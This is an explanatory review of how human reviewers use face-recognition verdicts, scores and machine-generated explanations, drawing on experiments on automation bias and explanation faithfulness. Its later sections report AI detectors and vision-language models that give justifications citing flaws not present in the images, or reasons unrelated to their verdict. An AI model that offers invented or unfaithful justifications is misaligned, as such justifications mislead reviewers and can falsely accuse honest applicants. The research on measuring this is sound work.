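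In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people made more errors by overruling the system when it was right than by accepting its mistakes. The system was right on 82 of the 84 pairs that each person judged with its advice, but people got only about 70 right. They must therefore have overturned about 12 to 14 correct verdicts each, depending on how many of the system's two errors they corrected. They did so even though the researchers had told them that the system was right 97.6 per cent of the time.

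People also missed the system's errors. In the same experiment, accuracy fell by 15 points on different-person pairs and by 5 points on same-person pairs when the verdict was wrong, though only four pairs had a wrong verdict.

Carragher and Hancock then built a system that made mistakes only on pairs that about nine in ten people or more had judged correctly without help. They expected people to correct those obvious mistakes, accept the other verdicts and so score higher than the system. Instead, people scored 82.9 per cent and the system 90.5 per cent, and a wrong verdict reduced accuracy even on these easy pairs. Another group, whose system made its mistakes on the hardest pairs, did just as well. This weakens the usual argument for human oversight, that a person will notice when the machine is obviously wrong.

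### Who relies on the verdict, and when?

People who trusted the system did better in ordinary cases but worse when its verdict was wrong, which is the kind of error a reviewer is there to catch. In the 2024 study, 130 of the 160 participants said beforehand that they trusted the system to help them. Their median improvement was 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who didn't. But when the verdict was wrong, the trusting group got only 53 per cent of pairs right, compared with 67 per cent for the distrustful group. Both groups had scored about 78 per cent on pairs of the same kind without a verdict. Each person saw only two wrong verdicts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

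Some participants used the advice well. Seventy-four equalled or beat the system's 95 per cent accuracy, and 15 of them made no mistakes, though with only 40 pairs some of those perfect scores were probably luck. The 74 were already better at matching faces, averaging 85.7 per cent without advice against 79.2 per cent for the rest. An organisation couldn't find these people by asking them how good they are, because confidence in one's own ability had no significant relation to accuracy.

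People could also reach the same score in very different ways. Of the 37 people who scored exactly 95 per cent, eight accepted every verdict. Another eight corrected both of the system's errors but overturned two correct verdicts.

Most participants seem to have known that they would lower the system's accuracy. When asked in advance how accurate they would be with a system that was right 95 per cent of the time, they predicted 81.5 per cent on average, and only 12 of the 160 expected to do better than the system.

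Time pressure makes people rely on the verdict more. Hua and colleagues showed each pair for two, five or ten seconds and then removed it from the screen. After seeing the verdict, people changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of pairs when they had two seconds and 14.8 per cent when they had ten. The extra changes nearly made up for the shorter viewing time, with final accuracy of 77.6 per cent after two seconds and 79.8 per cent after ten.

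It's less clear whether hurried people also accept more wrong verdicts. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell from its starting level by 44 per cent in the two-second condition, 45 per cent in the five-second and 31 per cent in the ten-second. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

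The difficulty of the face pairs seems to matter most when the system is often wrong. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) tested 320 people from five European countries in groups of 20. Each person judged 30 pairs, 24 of which showed the same person, from either a normal set or a set that earlier volunteers had found especially hard. After giving a first answer, most groups saw the system's verdict with a similarity score and could change their answer. The system was right on 95, 50 or 5 per cent of pairs.

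| System's accuracy | Normal pairs, before and after advice | Hard pairs, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

On normal pairs, people mostly resisted the terrible system's advice. On hard pairs, it lowered their scores by 16 points, more than twice as much as the good system raised them. In a survey afterwards, people who had judged normal pairs rated the better systems as more useful, while people who had judged hard pairs found good and bad systems about equally useful, which suggests they could not tell the two apart.

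No working system is wrong on 95 per cent of all cases, but a system could be wrong that often on one kind of case, such as a new type of fake. Reviewers would then rely on its verdict when they were least able to check it.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tested a system whose accuracy fell from 95 to 5 per cent. On normal pairs, people who didn't know anything had changed lost four points. People who received a notice at each change, without learning whether it was for better or worse, lost one. Such a notice is easy to add, but with 20 people in each group, the evidence that it works is weak.

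### Why does the verdict affect the answer?

There are at least three possible explanations. The label may bias perception, so that the reviewer looks less carefully at the faces or sees them as more alike than they are. It may shift the reviewer's criterion, so that they see the faces the same way but need less evidence to agree with the label. Or the reviewer may be sensibly deferring to an algorithm that is more accurate than they are.

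Biased perception may contribute when the label and faces appear together, but it isn't needed to explain why people follow a verdict. If labels distracted from the faces, people would become worse at telling same from different, and d' would fall. Howard and colleagues found no such fall, but this rules out only distraction. A label that made both matching and non-matching pairs look more alike would produce more "same" answers to both, and the resulting d' and c would look exactly like a shift in criterion. In Hua and colleagues' study, the faces had gone from the screen before the verdict appeared, yet people still changed about one answer in six. These changes can't have come from the photographs looking different, although people's memory of the faces may have changed.

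**Criterion.** Howard and colleagues' results fit this explanation best. A shift in criterion would also produce Carragher and Hancock's results if the labels were usually right, even though advice raised d' from 1.67 to 2.34 in their first experiment and had no effect of its own on c. Each "same" label makes the reviewer more willing to answer "same", and each "different" label makes them less willing. With equal numbers of each label, the two shifts cancel out in the overall c. Hits still go up and false alarms go down, which raises d', because most "same" labels are on same-person pairs.

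Howard and colleagues' percentages show how this works. Suppose people responded to labels exactly as those volunteers did, but the labels were right 97.6 per cent of the time:

Hit rate = 0.976 × 72% + 0.024 × 66% ≈ 71.9%

False alarm rate = 0.976 × 17% + 0.024 × 25% ≈ 17.2%

These rates give a d' of about 1.5, compared with 1.39 without labels, even though nobody has become better at comparing faces. The rise was larger in Carragher and Hancock's experiment, so their participants must have responded more strongly to the labels. That is reasonable, since they knew how accurate the system was.

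Some results look like sensible deference. In Hua and colleagues' study, when the system was right, people switched to its answer on 30 per cent of the pairs where they had only guessed, but on 6.7 per cent of those where they had felt sure. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, correct advice helped most on the pairs that people found hardest.

Carragher and Hancock found that a system right only 54.8 per cent of the time did not reduce accuracy, even when people had not learned how bad it was. They take this as further evidence that people can sense how good a system is. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because advice that is right about half the time can influence many answers without changing the total score. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues observed this on hard pairs, where people moved towards the 50 per cent system's suggestion 23 per cent of the time but their accuracy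 rose by only one point.

In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the system was right on 41 of every 42 pairs, so the odds in favour of any verdict were 41 to 1. A reviewer should overrule it only when the evidence from the faces favours the opposite answer by more than 41 to 1. On the standard signal detection model, a reviewer with a d' of 1.67 who followed this rule would correctly overrule about 8 per cent of the system's wrong verdicts and mistakenly overrule about 0.1 per cent of its correct ones. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad and that the reviewer and the system make errors independently.

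Even an ideal reviewer of average ability would therefore miss more than nine in ten of this system's errors, so missing errors is not in itself a sign of blind trust. The real participants differed from the ideal mainly in how often they overruled correct verdicts. They did this about 15 per cent of the time.

Hua and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. When a person's first answer disagreed with the system's, the system was right roughly nine times in ten, but people changed their answer only about half the time. They were only slightly more likely to change when the system was right, switching from about half of their wrong answers and about 40 per cent of their right ones.

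Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*. They compared Carragher and Hancock's data with statistical models of more and less efficient ways a person might combine their own judgement with advice. People's performance came closest to the least efficient models.

The evidence therefore suggests that seeing the algorithm's verdict shifts people's criterion for calling a pair a match. The shift depends partly on how unsure they feel and far too little on how accurate the system is. People defer much less than they should to a very good system, and on hard pairs they defer even to a very bad one.

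### When is a less accurate team worth having?

Suppose an algorithm is right on 98 of 100 cases. A reviewer checks all 100, corrects one of the two errors and overturns four correct verdicts. That leaves 98 + 1 − 4 = 95 correct decisions. If all errors are equally serious, the organisation would do better without the reviewer.

Errors rarely cost the same. Say that both of the algorithm's errors were false matches and that the four overturned verdicts turned away honest customers. Call the cost of accepting an impostor F and the cost of rejecting an honest customer R:

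Cost without the reviewer = 2F

Cost with the reviewer = F + 4R

Ignoring wages, the reviewer is worth having if an impostor costs the bank more than four times as much as a lost customer. If an impostor costs £5,000 and a lost customer £100, the reviewer cuts the total cost of errors from £10,000 to £5,400. If an impostor costs only £300, the reviewer raises the total from £600 to £700.

The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts one honest customer whom the algorithm had rejected, but also overturns four correct rejections. The total is still 95 out of 100, but four more impostors now have accounts. The cost R also depends on what happens to a rejected person. A traveller whom the guard sends to a second officer may be delayed a few minutes, while an applicant with no other proof of identity may lose access to a bank account.

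In the 2024 trust study, the average participant corrected about 1.1 of the system's two errors and overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct verdicts. At those rates, review does more good than harm if a corrected error would have been more than 2.4 times as harmful as a new one.

That ratio gets much worse as the algorithm improves. If the system made one error in 1,000 cases instead of one in 20, and reviewers still corrected 55 per cent of errors and overturned 7 per cent of correct verdicts, then in 1,000 cases they would correct about half an error and create about 70 new ones. Review would do more good than harm only if a corrected error was well over 100 times as harmful as a new one. Reviewers would probably overrule the system less often if it were almost never wrong, and most real pairs are easier than those in the test. Even so, asking a person to confirm every verdict of a very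 accurate algorithm makes sense only if one kind of error is disastrous or reviewers very rarely overturn a correct verdict.

### Would professionals do better?

Everyone in these experiments was a student, a paid volunteer or an online participant. Carragher and Hancock's participants received £2.50 each and faced no consequences for letting an impostor through. One could reasonably expect a border guard to take more care.

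Passport officers did no better than untrained people in the tests by White and colleagues or in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, even though the second study used candidate lists from the algorithm the officers worked with. There is therefore little reason to expect ordinary officers to spot many more of an algorithm's mistakes than untrained people would. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues in which professional reviewers, like novices, made more errors as the algorithm's list of candidates got longer.

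Even specialists respond to a machine's suggestions. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive search results with the closest match first. The researchers secretly shuffled the results, and the examiners spent more time on whichever print was listed first.

All of these studies of professionals with software involved searching a list, so they don't show how an officer responds to a bare "match" or "mismatch" on one pair.

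Facial examiners can reasonably be expected to do better at that task, because skill greatly increases how often it makes sense to overrule the system. A reviewer with a d' of 3 would get about 93 per cent of pairs right alone. With the same system, where the odds are 41 to 1 in favour of its verdict, the signal detection model predicts that this reviewer could catch about 60 per cent of the system's errors while overturning only 0.3 per cent of its correct verdicts. A reviewer with a d' of 1.67 would catch only 8 per cent of the errors. The advantage would be smaller if skilled people and algorithms tend to fail on the same faces.

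Experience with the system could also change professionals' behaviour. In the trust study, average trust rose slightly after only 40 pairs with advice, and 14 of the 30 people who had distrusted the system said afterwards that it had helped them. Seeing thousands of correct verdicts might stop a guard at an e-gate from habitually overruling them. But in the nearest laboratory equivalent, Fysh and Bindemann's third group saw 140 pairs without a wrong label and then did badly when wrong labels appeared.

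## What explanations can these systems give, and are they true?

A reviewer who sees only the word "match" can check it against nothing but the two faces. An explanation could help by giving the reviewer something specific to look for. But a face algorithm has no reasons of the kind a person could give. It only measures how closely two templates agree, each of them often a list of 512 numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

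similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose a template had only three numbers, and two pictures produced (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, which is a "match" at a threshold of 0.90. No number in the sum stands for a nose or a jaw. The system learns to produce these numbers by being trained to tell people apart, and each number can depend on the whole picture.

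Somebody therefore has to construct the explanation separately, and it can be wrong in two ways. It can misdescribe the picture, for example by mentioning a scar that isn't there. It can also describe the picture correctly but be wrong about why the algorithm produced its result. Both faces may have a cleft chin, but if covering the chins leaves the score unchanged, the chins are not why the algorithm matched them. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how far an explanation reflects what produced the output.

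### Maps of the face

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the regions said to have driven the output. The simplest way to make one is to cover part of a face and see what happens to the score. Knoche, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, did this in five steps:

1. Compute the similarity of the two original pictures.
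2. Cover a small square of one picture and compute the similarity again.
3. Record the change at that spot.
4. Move the square by five pixels and repeat, until it has passed over the whole picture.
5. Average the changes wherever squares overlapped, and colour the face accordingly.

If covering the nose lowers the similarity from 0.70 to 0.62, the nose was making the faces more alike, and the map shows it in green. If covering the eyes raises the similarity to 0.73, the eyes were making the faces less alike, and the map shows them in red. Knoche and colleagues used squares of three sizes to cover parts of pictures 112 pixels wide, and their formula gives 1,058 covered versions of each picture.

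This method doesn't need access to the algorithm's internals, so a bank could apply it to a product it had bought. But Knoche and colleagues found that the size of the square strongly affected the map, and that its colour mattered too, though neither has anything to do with the faces. They averaged the maps from the three sizes, which gives a smoother result but doesn't show which map was right. In their examples, the forehead was marked as similar even when the pictures showed different people, apparently because foreheads contain so little information. A reviewer could easily take a green forehead as evidence of a match.

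In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) covered many small squares of the image at once, in random patterns, and calculated how each pixel's visibility correlated with the similarity score. Pixels with a positive correlation form a similarity map, and those with a negative correlation form a dissimilarity map. They argue that the similarity map should be used to explain a match and the dissimilarity map to explain a non-match. That makes sense, because showing a refused traveller what his face has in common with the portrait doesn't explain why the gate refused him.

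Gradient methods work backwards through the network to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This is much faster than covering parts of the image, but it requires access to the network, and the results can jump sharply between neighbouring pixels, which produces speckled maps. It also measures something different, since a tiny change to the pixels of a nose may have little effect even if removing the nose would have a large one.

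The same three researchers tried to reduce the speckling in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024). They made a separate gradient map for each number in the template, then added the maps, weighting each by its number's contribution to the similarity. They compared the result with earlier methods by deleting the pixels each map marked as most important and measuring the face algorithm's accuracy on what was left. A good map should produce a large fall in accuracy, so lower figures are better.

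| Method | Accuracy after deletion, similarity maps | Accuracy after deletion, dissimilarity maps |
|---|---|---|
| Covering squares in turn | 25.7% | 75.5% |
| Covering random patterns | 24.5% | 81.4% |
| Gradient of the final score | 26.0% | 49.7% |
| Gradient of each template number | 24.2% | 44.0% |

The four methods did almost equally well on similarity maps but differed widely on dissimilarity maps. When the researchers deleted the pixels that the covering methods marked as dissimilar, the algorithm was still right at least three-quarters of the time, so those pixels can't have mattered much. The gap between methods was much smaller when the researchers instead added marked pixels to a blank picture. They also devised the test themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Still, the results suggest that explanations of rejections, which matter most to wrongly refused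 applicants, depend heavily on the choice of method.

Even an accurate heat map doesn't show why a region mattered. A highlighted nose could mean that the nose's shape affected the result, or that a shadow beside it did. In *Empowering Morphing Attack Detection using Interpretable Image-Text Foundation Model*, Patwardhan, Ramachandra and Venkatesh (2025) argue that heat maps are too noisy and imprecise for border staff without technical training to interpret.

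### Named parts

In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) tried to explain scores in the terms people use for faces. Their software divides each picture into 13 regions, including the eyes, nose and background. It blanks the same region in both pictures and recomputes the similarity score. If the score falls from 0.70 to 0.64 without the noses, the noses contributed 0.06. The software produces a chart of the parts as well as a map.

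Two parts can also carry the same information, so blanking one eye may change the score very little if the other is still visible. The researchers therefore also removed parts cumulatively, taking out whichever one changed the score most at each step.

A large region usually affects the score more than a small one, so Doh and colleagues adjust each result for size. Their formula gives a part four times the weight if it is half as large in both pictures. An eyebrow that changed the score by 0.01 can therefore look as important as a region twice its size that changed it by 0.04. This adjustment is a reasonable way to compare parts, but a reviewer who took the chart as a breakdown of the score would misread it.

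The larger problem is that people chose the parts. Hair and ears have no region of their own. If an algorithm relied on skin texture across the whole face, the chart would still have to divide that effect among eyes, nose and cheeks, and would look just as convincing. Doh and colleagues acknowledge that human concepts can bias an explanation. To limit this, they ranked the parts by their influence on the algorithm's templates over 200 pictures and kept the top eight. But the ranking varied from picture to picture, so the parts that matter in general may not be the ones that matter in the case under review.

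### Explanations in words

More recent work has mostly used vision-language models, which take images and text as input and generate text. They can produce a paragraph that any reviewer can read. Whether that paragraph is related to the verdict depends on how the system is built.

The simplest arrangement is to keep the existing face algorithm and have a vision-language model describe why the two pictures match. The second model receives the pictures, and perhaps the algorithm's score and verdict, but not the templates or the calculation. Its description may be accurate and useful, but it can't be the algorithm's reason, so labeling it "reason for match" on screen would mislead the reviewer. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers had given such models a face algorithm's score and decision.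 The models became more accurate, but their descriptions also included invented or unverifiable facial details.

Alternatively, one model can both decide and explain. Estrada-Real and colleagues gave four openly available models 200,000 pairs of photographs and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 1 with a short justification. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, was 1.3 per cent for the best model, Google's Gemma, and 5.6 per cent for the best of three dedicated face algorithms. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, however, Gemma missed 21 per cent of genuine pairs, while the dedicated algorithms missed about 6 per cent.

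Those figures may understate how far Gemma trails the dedicated algorithms. One of them, AdaFace, had an equal error rate of 5.6 per cent here, but Lu and colleagues had measured its accuracy at 99.3 per cent on pairs from the same collection. An organisation that wants the deciding model to explain itself would therefore lose much accuracy at the strict thresholds that identity checks use.

Having one model do both jobs doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the justification is a separate output and need not describe what produced the score. Estrada-Real and colleagues also passed the scores and justifications of two models to a third, which gave a final score. When the third model had the pictures and the scores, the best equal error rate was 1.08 per cent, and adding the justifications lowered it only to 1.06. Without the pictures, adding the justifications raised it slightly,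 from 1.17 to 1.22. The justifications seem to have contained almost no information about identity beyond what the scores captured.

*VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) tied the text more closely to a face algorithm by having a small language model generate the explanation directly from a face recognition network's two templates. But the language model learned from explanations written without any face algorithm. To produce them, the researchers had a Llama model describe each face separately, then told it whether the faces in a pair matched and had it combine their descriptions into a paragraph of similarities and differences.

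One training text, for two pictures of the same woman, gives "the level of detail regarding facial hair" as their minor difference, which is a difference between two descriptions rather than two faces. VerLM's own explanations show the effects of this training. One describes both people as having dark brown hair and a defined jawline, but then lists hair colour and facial structure as reasons why they are different people.

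Hannan and colleagues evaluated VerLM by how closely its texts resembled the Llama model's. It scored 0.90 for similarity of meaning, and a simpler system without VerLM's component for comparing two faces scored 0.89. A measure that barely separates the two systems can't show whether the features mentioned in the text affected the verdict. The researchers leave tests of faithfulness to future work.

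Explanations of suspected morphs have similar problems. In *Towards Zero-Shot Differential Morphing Attack Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shekhawat, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini a trusted photograph and a suspect one. Their prompt listed things to look for, such as blending faults and differences in the hairline, and told the models to always give an answer and an explanation, however difficult the case. This reduces refusals, but it also requires a model to give a reason even when it has found none. Each model answered three times, and a single "yes" was enough to count the picture as a morph, so the other two answers could contain reasons for the opposite verdict.

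Patwardhan and colleagues' morph detector chooses between two prewritten sentences, one for genuine photographs and one for morphs, instead of generating free text. It selects the sentence closer to the picture. The chosen sentence is faithful in a narrow sense, because its closeness to the picture decides the case. But every morph gets the same sentence, so the reviewer doesn't know where to look. Longer, more descriptive sentences generally made detection worse.

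### How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

The most direct test is to remove the evidence the explanation points to and see whether the verdict changes. But blanking any part of a face damages the picture, so a fair test also involves blanking an equal area that the explanation did not mark. If blanking the jaw lowers the similarity score by 0.10 and blanking an equal area elsewhere lowers it by 0.08, only 0.02 of the drop is specific to the jaw.

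An explanation is easier to check when the right answer is known beforehand. Knoche and colleagues copied part of one face into a picture of another, so they knew exactly which region was identical. In all three of their examples, the explanation map marked the copied region as similar, though less clearly when they had copied only one eye and the mouth.

Another test replaces the algorithm's learned settings with random ones and draws the map again. The scrambled algorithm can't recognise anyone, so if the map still highlights the eyes and nose, the mapping method is bad and must be tracing outlines in the picture. A map that changes completely doesn't prove that the method is good, because the original map may still have marked the wrong regions.

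These tests are harder to apply to text, because a sentence such as "the jawlines match" doesn't identify exact pixels. Researchers therefore mostly check written claims against the image. The system in *OmniHallu* (2026) splits a text into single claims and checks them with specialised tools, such as an object detector, then a language model combines the results. On 300 samples, the claims it extracted covered an average of 92 per cent of those that people had listed. Checks like this can catch invented details, but a text could describe the image accurately without mentioning anything that affected the score.

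People checking claims by eye may miss many errors. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), 40 volunteers had 15 seconds to judge whether each AI-generated text fitted its image. Some false statements were much harder to detect than others. The median response to one of the harder ones took only 2.3 seconds, which suggests that many people accepted it without looking closely.

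### Right verdict, wrong evidence

The best figures on invented evidence come from detectors of forged faces. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Cue Is Evidence*, took the pictures that each detector had classified correctly and counted how many came with at least one unsupported statement. A statement counts as unsupported if it fails any of three conditions:

- The flaw it describes is present in the picture.
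- A person could verify the flaw at the picture's resolution.
- The statement is specific enough to locate, unlike "the image looks unnatural".

They tested ten earlier detectors and their own on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated videos. The table shows the new detector and four of the earlier ones, including the best and worst. Detectors that make more statements have more chances to get one wrong, so the last column repeats the count with one randomly chosen statement per picture.

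| Detector | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with an unsupported statement | Same, one random statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFAA | 94.8% | 62.8% | 49.8% |
| FakeVLM | 98.2% | 48.7% | 37.5% |
| FakeShield | 98.4% | 41.2% | 30.9% |
| PATE-Forensics | 98.9% | 36.4% | 26.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99.1% | 21.6% | 11.5% |

Out of 1,000 pictures, PATE-Forensics would classify 989 correctly, but about 360 of those would come with at least one statement that the picture didn't support. On WildDF, a collection of forgeries from the internet, the earlier detectors ranged from 36.5 to 71.6 per cent. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the accompanying text is reliable.

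Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. The labels record how somebody made a forgery, but the traces are often too faint to see in the final picture. The researchers found visible evidence for 51.6 per cent of the labelled flaws in the samples they inspected from FaceForensics++, and for only 21.4 per cent in those from WildDF. A detector trained on such labels learns to report, for example, a blending fault along the jaw whether or not one is visible.

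With standard training, a larger teaching model reduced the rate of unsupported evidence by only two to four percentage points. Filtering the labels helped more. Zhou and colleagues blanked the image regions most relevant to each labelled flaw and checked whether this made the flaw harder to predict than blanking equally large regions elsewhere. In training, they gave little weight to flaws that failed this test or that the teaching model could predict only by copying the label.

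The measure counts vague statements along with invented ones, so 36 to 63 per cent is not the rate at which detectors make things up. Another model judges the statements, and it agreed with a majority of human annotators 87.4 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues also chose the version of their own detector that scored best on this measure in a held-out sample, which probably gave it some advantage. Like other checks against the image, the measure can't show whether a visible flaw influenced the verdict.

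One recent result seems to point the other way. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) asked six general-purpose models whether faces were real or AI-generated, and why. A manual check of the reasons found no invented flaws. But a single researcher did the check, and it covered only ten pictures, which each model judged five times. A model that invented evidence for one picture in ten would have about a one in three chance of showing none in a sample of ten.

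Salamon and colleagues' categories also made invented evidence harder to find. They planned to record a hallucination only when the verdict was correct and the evidence false. If a model called a genuine photograph fake because of a flaw that wasn't there, they counted that as an incorrect detection. This kind of invention would be the most harmful to an honest bank customer, because the reviewer would receive a specific, false accusation. The absence of invented flaws may also be partly due to the sharper pictures, which gave the models more to find.

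### Smaller differences, more contradictions

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves more when differences are harder to see. They showed each model pairs of everyday scenes that differed in one detail, such as a missing object or a changed colour, and asked whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. Answering "yes" to both, for example, is a contradiction. The table shows how often five of the twelve models contradicted themselves.

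| Model | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 14.6% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.5% | 21.9% | 27.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16.5% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.5% | 29.7% | 12.5% |

Lv and colleagues suggest that models fall back on guesses and habits of language when they can't make out a small difference. But contradictions increased for only five of the twelve models, including all three proprietary ones, and decreased for the other seven. They probably decreased because weaker models didn't notice the small differences at all. On a separate set of pairs with several differences, the models whose contradictions had decreased were mostly the worst at noticing that anything had changed. A model that wrongly sees two pictures as identical will consistently answer "same", so consistent answers don't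 prove that its explanation is sound.

The researchers also compared the parts of the picture that influenced a model with the text it generated. Sometimes the right region had influenced the model, but the text still described it incorrectly. In the model they examined most closely, the picture's influence decreased steadily as the text got longer. The pictures showed scenes, not faces, so the percentages won't carry over to identity checks, but two similar faces also differ only in small details.

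### Why are borderline cases the worst?

A pair in the review queue usually has a middling score, which means that the faces are alike in many ways and different in several others. A model can therefore generate true statements to support either verdict. In one example from Estrada-Real and colleagues, the model Qwen gave a pair a score of 0.75 and generated a text describing how closely the faces' structure and proportions aligned. That score is below about 0.77, the threshold where Qwen's two error rates were equal, so it means "different people". A reviewer would have received a rejection along with reasons for acceptance. For the same pair, Gemma's text described differences in the nose and chin.

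A small change in the score can also reverse the verdict. An explanation written to justify the verdict then has to change completely, even though the evidence in the faces is the same. A written explanation can therefore make a narrow decision look clear, unless it includes how close the score was to the threshold.

Shared features are also weak evidence in these cases, because different-person pairs reach the review queue when the two people look alike. Suppose 40 per cent of people have thick eyebrows. Two pictures of one person will both show them about 40 per cent of the time, and pictures of two random people 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Thick eyebrows in both pictures therefore multiply the odds of a match by 2.5. But if a lookalike of someone with thick eyebrows has them 90 per cent of the time, the figure for different people rises to 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.9), and the multiplier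 falls to 40/36, or about 1.1. An explanation that cites the eyebrows is still true, but it barely helps the reviewer decide whether the pictures match.

Estrada-Real and colleagues found confident errors of this kind. In one, Gemma gave two different people a score of 0.92, with an explanation that described their eyes, nose and mouth as nearly identical. The researchers judged the explanation specific and well grounded in the pictures, although it supported a false match.

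Many borderline cases also involve poor pictures, which leave less to describe accurately. The safest output for such a pair may be to say that the picture shows no clear reason for either verdict. Shekhawat and colleagues' prompt ruled that out by requiring an explanation in every case.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

A reviewer has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. How the face algorithm reached its result matters only if it helps with that decision. Suppose a second model generates a text describing a mole on the left cheek in both pictures. If the mole is there, it is useful evidence, even if the algorithm's score would have been the same without it. This is a good argument for showing such texts as suggestions about where to look, not as explanations of the algorithm's score.

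An explanation of a wrong verdict can also expose the mistake. Estrada-Real and colleagues describe a pair in which one photograph contained a second face. Two models wrongly rejected the pair, and their explanations mentioned a difference in gender, which would alert a person that something had gone wrong. In another case, Gemma's explanation was correct that two other models had compared the wrong people, but Gemma still lowered its score to take account of their verdicts.

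These examples come from photographs of several people, whereas a passport portrait shows one face. The errors that matter most with passport portraits are false matches between lookalikes, and an accurate list of the features two lookalikes share would make a false match more convincing.

An experiment could separate useful evidence from mere persuasion. Reviewers would judge the same pairs with the same verdicts, some of them wrong, in one of four conditions:

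- The verdict alone.
- The verdict with a text about that pair.
- The verdict with an equally fluent text that a model had generated after being told the opposite verdict.
- A list of places to look, without any conclusion.

If the texts direct reviewers to real evidence, d' should be higher with the text about the pair than with the verdict alone, and reviewers should catch more wrong verdicts. If the texts only persuade, reviewers will move towards the answer the text supports, even when it is wrong. The list of places would show whether the benefit comes from looking more carefully. If it does, the system could leave out the argument.

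## Do scores and explanations improve the reviewer's judgement?

Scores and explanations improve judgement only slightly, as far as anyone has measured. In the most direct test, people who saw a similarity score beside the AI's verdict did a little better when the verdict was right and no better when it was wrong. Heat maps improved accuracy in some experiments on fake faces but not in others. The participants in these studies were students, paid online workers and other members of the public. No published controlled experiment seems to have measured how well professional identity reviewers decide when given a saliency map or a written reason.

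### Scores when impostors are rare

A score shows how close the system came to giving the opposite answer, which a verdict alone does not. A reviewer could rely on the system when the score is far from the threshold and study the faces more carefully when it is close.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. Of the 160 face pairs, 16 showed different people, and participants knew to expect about one in ten. For each pair, participants first answered alone, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the system's output and answered again. One group of 54 Londoners saw a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The researchers told both groups that the system had scored over 99.9 per cent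 on earlier pairs.

Sensitivity (d') rose by almost the same amount in both groups, but the criterion differed. People who saw only verdicts were more biased towards answering "match", so they wrongly accepted more pairs of different people. This bias was already present in the first 40 pairs, and it appeared even in the answers they gave before seeing the verdict on a pair. In the group that saw scores, the bias developed more slowly and stayed smaller.

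The researchers also measured how far each answer moved, as a share of how far it could have moved. For a move towards "same", the formula is:

change = (second rating − first rating) / (6 − first rating)

Someone who went from 4 to 5 made half of the possible change, since (5 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 0.5. People who saw scores changed their answers less when the score was close to the threshold, while those who saw only verdicts changed theirs by about the same amount whatever the score. The second group therefore became too confident about the pairs for which the system's verdict was least certain.

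Mueller and colleagues recommend that users always see the score. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the system made no mistakes on the 160 pairs, so nobody could reject wrong advice, which is a large part of a reviewer's job. It's also unclear whether seeing verdicts without scores caused the lean towards "match". A further 111 people who saw no system output leaned that way too, and not significantly less than the group with verdicts. The large number of genuine pairs may have caused this lean by itself, in which case the scores helped by reducing it.

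### A score beside a verdict

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used FaceNet, an openly available face algorithm that did make mistakes. It got 92.9 per cent of their face pairs right. In one of their three experiments, 75 people in Germany judged 160 pairs while seeing the algorithm's verdict. For half the pairs, they also saw a similarity percentage.

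Showing the percentage raised accuracy by only 1.13 percentage points. When the verdict was right, the percentage increased the odds of a correct answer by about 36 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, the odds were about 27 per cent lower with the percentage, though this difference could be due to chance. People also chose the "definitely" answers more often when they saw the percentage, but they didn't report feeling more confident or rate the advice as more useful.

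This result is disappointing because most of the wrong verdicts had similarity percentages close to the threshold, so a reviewer who distrusted verdicts in that range could have caught some of the errors. Kokje and colleagues think the extra information simply increased people's trust in the system, whether it was right or wrong.

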